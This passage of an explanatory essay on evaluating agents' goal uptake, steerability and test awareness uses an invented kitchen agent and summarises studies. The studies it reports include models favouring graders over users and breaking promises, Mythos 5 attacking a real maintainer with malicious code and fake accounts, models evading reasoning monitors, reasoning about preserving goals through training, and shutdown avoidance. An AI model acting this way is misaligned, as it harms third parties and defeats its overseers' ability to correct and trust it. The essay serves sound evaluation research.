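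The judge's known error rates then go out of date. Suppose it initially classified 91% of endorsed goals and 91% of unendorsed goals correctly, and the true endorsed share was 80%. After training, it still approves 91% of endorsed goals but rejects only 30% of unendorsed ones, and the true share has fallen to 60%. The judge now approves 82.6% of all goals. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an endorsed share of about 90%, which looks like a ten-point rise even though the true share has fallen by 20 points.

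A held-out judge, whose scores never enter the reward, is the obvious remedy, but people still optimize for its scores indirectly if they use them to choose which checkpoint to keep. If 20 checkpoints all have a true endorsed share of 80%, each is scored on 683 labels, and the owner picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about three percentage points too high on average.

Another remedy is to check behaviour against the labels. One group of raters sees only the descriptions, and another sees only recordings of the same episodes. If the first group endorses 85% and the second 60%, many of the descriptions leave out something raters object to. This check would catch the drawer case, but recordings take longer to judge, and an agent that opens a drawer to count napkins may look the same as one that is snooping. The owner could also stop rewarding the endorsed share and only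 monitor it, but anyone who keeps rewriting the generator's prompt until the number improves is still training on it by hand.

Training against bad behaviour has a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may teach a model only what the grader rewards in particular settings, without changing what it pursues. They cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

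### Whose approval the agent follows

An agent that does what its owner asks may be responding to the owner or to a grader that happens to reward the same thing. Its behavior is the same in both cases until the owner and the grader disagree.

Højmark and colleagues created that disagreement with synthetic documents such as news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and another authority $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$, and trained a second copy on the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's output shows the feature, the basic measure is

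$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model's preference matches the grader's. Most of the features were matters of taste, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks, so any preference for one option should come from the documents.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late training against all three rivals (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). Gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

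Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. An evaluator who saw only the last condition would conclude that the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one, because it kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76%.

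A high compliance rate is weak evidence of steerability if the agent is also rewarded for complying. To test the kitchen agent, the owner could ask for salads in some branches while the scoring rewards soup, and ask for soup in others while the scoring rewards salads. Suppose the agent makes salads in 70% of episodes when only the scoring favours them, and in 30% when only the owner does. It then follows the scoring over the owner by 40 percentage points, even if it makes salads 90% of the time when both favour them. Someone who controls the scoring can still steer such an agent, but perhaps not after scoring stops. This test matters for a generator trained by reinforcement learning, but LMA3's policy has no beliefs about graders.

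The owner can't reliably run this test by writing the scorer's preference into the prompt, because a capable model may recognize it as a test. Højmark and colleagues used training documents partly for this reason. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's style.

### Agents that recognise tests

A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort any of these measures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this in detail because of an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a hacking test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, with simulated tools. They edited the summary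 to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. So asking the kitchen agent whether it understands a ban would be a poor substitute for watching the bin.

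The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment, because later Anthropic models considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

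A model may also hold back because it can't succeed. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles rather than concerns about harm or scope. Similarly, if the kitchen agent can't lift the lid of the bin, its perfect record isn't evidence that it follows the ban.

An agent's belief that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. An agent that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates misbehaviour. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it expects no real victims. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model suspects a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos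 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real.

The problem appears to be growing. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Even reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it recognises an evaluation. OpenAI found that by the end of one capabilities-focused training run, reasoning about tests and training had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in either.

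*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, that reinforcing an action now could make it more likely later. The model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve goals they didn't want. An agent that reasoned this way might adopt an injected goal to avoid being changed, then drop it once training ended. The goal would then appear to have a short half-life, which the owner might wrongly attribute to the agent's memory.

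For the kitchen agent, the best precaution is to take test situations from the ordinary log rather than invent them. If leftovers sit beside an open bin only on test days, the agent can tell that it is being tested. The owner can also compare compliance in tests with compliance when the same situation arises naturally, and plant a fourth fault in which the agent obeys a ban only when the scene looks staged. These checks can reveal whether the agent behaves differently in tests and ordinary training, but they won't detect an agent that always suspects a test, because it will behave the same way in both.

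### Who can steer

The measures of uptake so far treat every request as coming from the owner. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to elicit forbidden behaviour.

The study added one of two short suffixes to prompts from 76 scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying oneself. One suffix encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3 showed the unwanted behaviour in 81.69% of responses with the first suffix and 2.82% with the second. The 4-billion-parameter version did so in 71.83% and 4.23%. With the second suffix, the difference between the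 two models is about one response.

On the study's measure, the larger model is more steerable, with a gap of 79 points against 68 for the smaller one. But part of that lead comes from the harmful suffix working better on the larger model. A higher score is safer only if the extra responsiveness is to people who should have control. The experiment didn't vary who was asking, since both suffixes arrived through the same prompt. It therefore shows that the model can be steered in either direction, but not whether it would favour its owner over a stranger.

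The kitchen agent's owner can measure this by injecting the same goals through two channels, one reserved for the owner and one open to anybody, such as a note on the worktop. Suppose the slope of uptake is 0.5 for the owner's channel and 0.4 for the note. Another agent with slopes of 0.3 and 0.02 would respond less to its owner but probably be safer in a shared house.

Authority can also differ by type of request. The owner might let only residents add goals but let any visitor stop the agent, because a needless stop usually does little harm. One exception is a visitor stopping the agent while it is turning off the gas.

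Developers have few good ways to keep one kind of steering while removing the other. The study discusses erasing dangerous knowledge, encrypting the model and releasing weights that break if fine-tuned. According to the study, the only method in wide use is to keep the weights private and offer access through a controlled interface. This makes tampering harder, but outsiders can still prompt the model.

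### Seven numbers for one agent

The invented kitchen agent has a slope of 0.5, a half-life of 4,000 episodes, veto compliance of 100% by wording and 25% by meaning, an endorsed share of 80% of goals and 33% of steps, and drift of 0.30. Here are two attempts to combine these measurements into a single score. Each uses equal weights, scores the half-life as a fraction of 10,000 episodes, and subtracts drift from 1 so that higher looks better.

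| Component | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half-life | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Veto compliance | 1.00 (wording) | 0.25 (meaning) |
| Endorsed share | 0.80 (goals) | 0.33 (steps) |
| 1 − drift | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Both columns describe the same agent. In the average, a high score on one component can also offset a failure on another. If compliance by meaning fell from 25% to zero and the slope rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the second score would still be 0.44, even though the ban would no longer work at all. An agent also scores well on the last component if it never changes its goals.

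Together, the slope and half-life show that the owner can add goals but has to keep renewing them. With five branches and 2,000 proposals from each, sampling error alone could put the half-life anywhere from about 3,100 to 5,500 episodes, so the owner should repeat the injections about every 3,100 episodes.

These injections can't fix the main problem, which is that two-thirds of the agent's steps go to goals people don't endorse. The highest dose of table-laying moved only five percentage points of proposals. Changing the selection rule would do more. Cutting the selection weights of unendorsed goals to a third of their current values would raise the endorsed share of steps from 33% to 60%, if the generator and judge stayed the same.

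The ban needs attention first, because the agent has mostly kept the banned goal under other names. The drift of 0.30 is the hardest result to act on, because mastery explained about two-thirds of a shift that size in the control branches.

There are no established thresholds for what to do next, so the owner should write some down before seeing the results. A reasonable set of rules would look like this:

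| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Continue | Bans hold by meaning, in tests and in ordinary episodes; people endorse most of the steps; learning explains the drift; the measures caught the planted faults |
| Intervene | A measure shows a fault, but the agent has done nothing irreversible and has responded to similar corrections |
| Roll back | The agent has learned a forbidden goal, or corrections fail in forked branches, and an earlier checkpoint is free of the fault |

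The condition about the earlier checkpoint is easy to overlook. Rolling the kitchen agent back would discard its cooking skills and restore the same generator, whose outputs would probably get past the same text-matching filter in the same way. Rollback makes more sense for faults that have entered a network's weights, because Shao and colleagues found that repairs may be incomplete.

On these results, the owner should intervene by restating the ban as an outcome, putting it in every generator prompt, applying it to subgoals, and cutting the weights of unendorsed goals. The owner should try these changes in forked branches first, with raters who watch recordings, and keep the existing checkpoint. If food still goes into the bin at close to the old rate after 8,000 episodes, the owner should pause training and replace the generator. If the forbidden goal had been lighting a fire in a real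 kitchen, the owner should have stopped the agent at the first attempt, whatever the other six numbers were.
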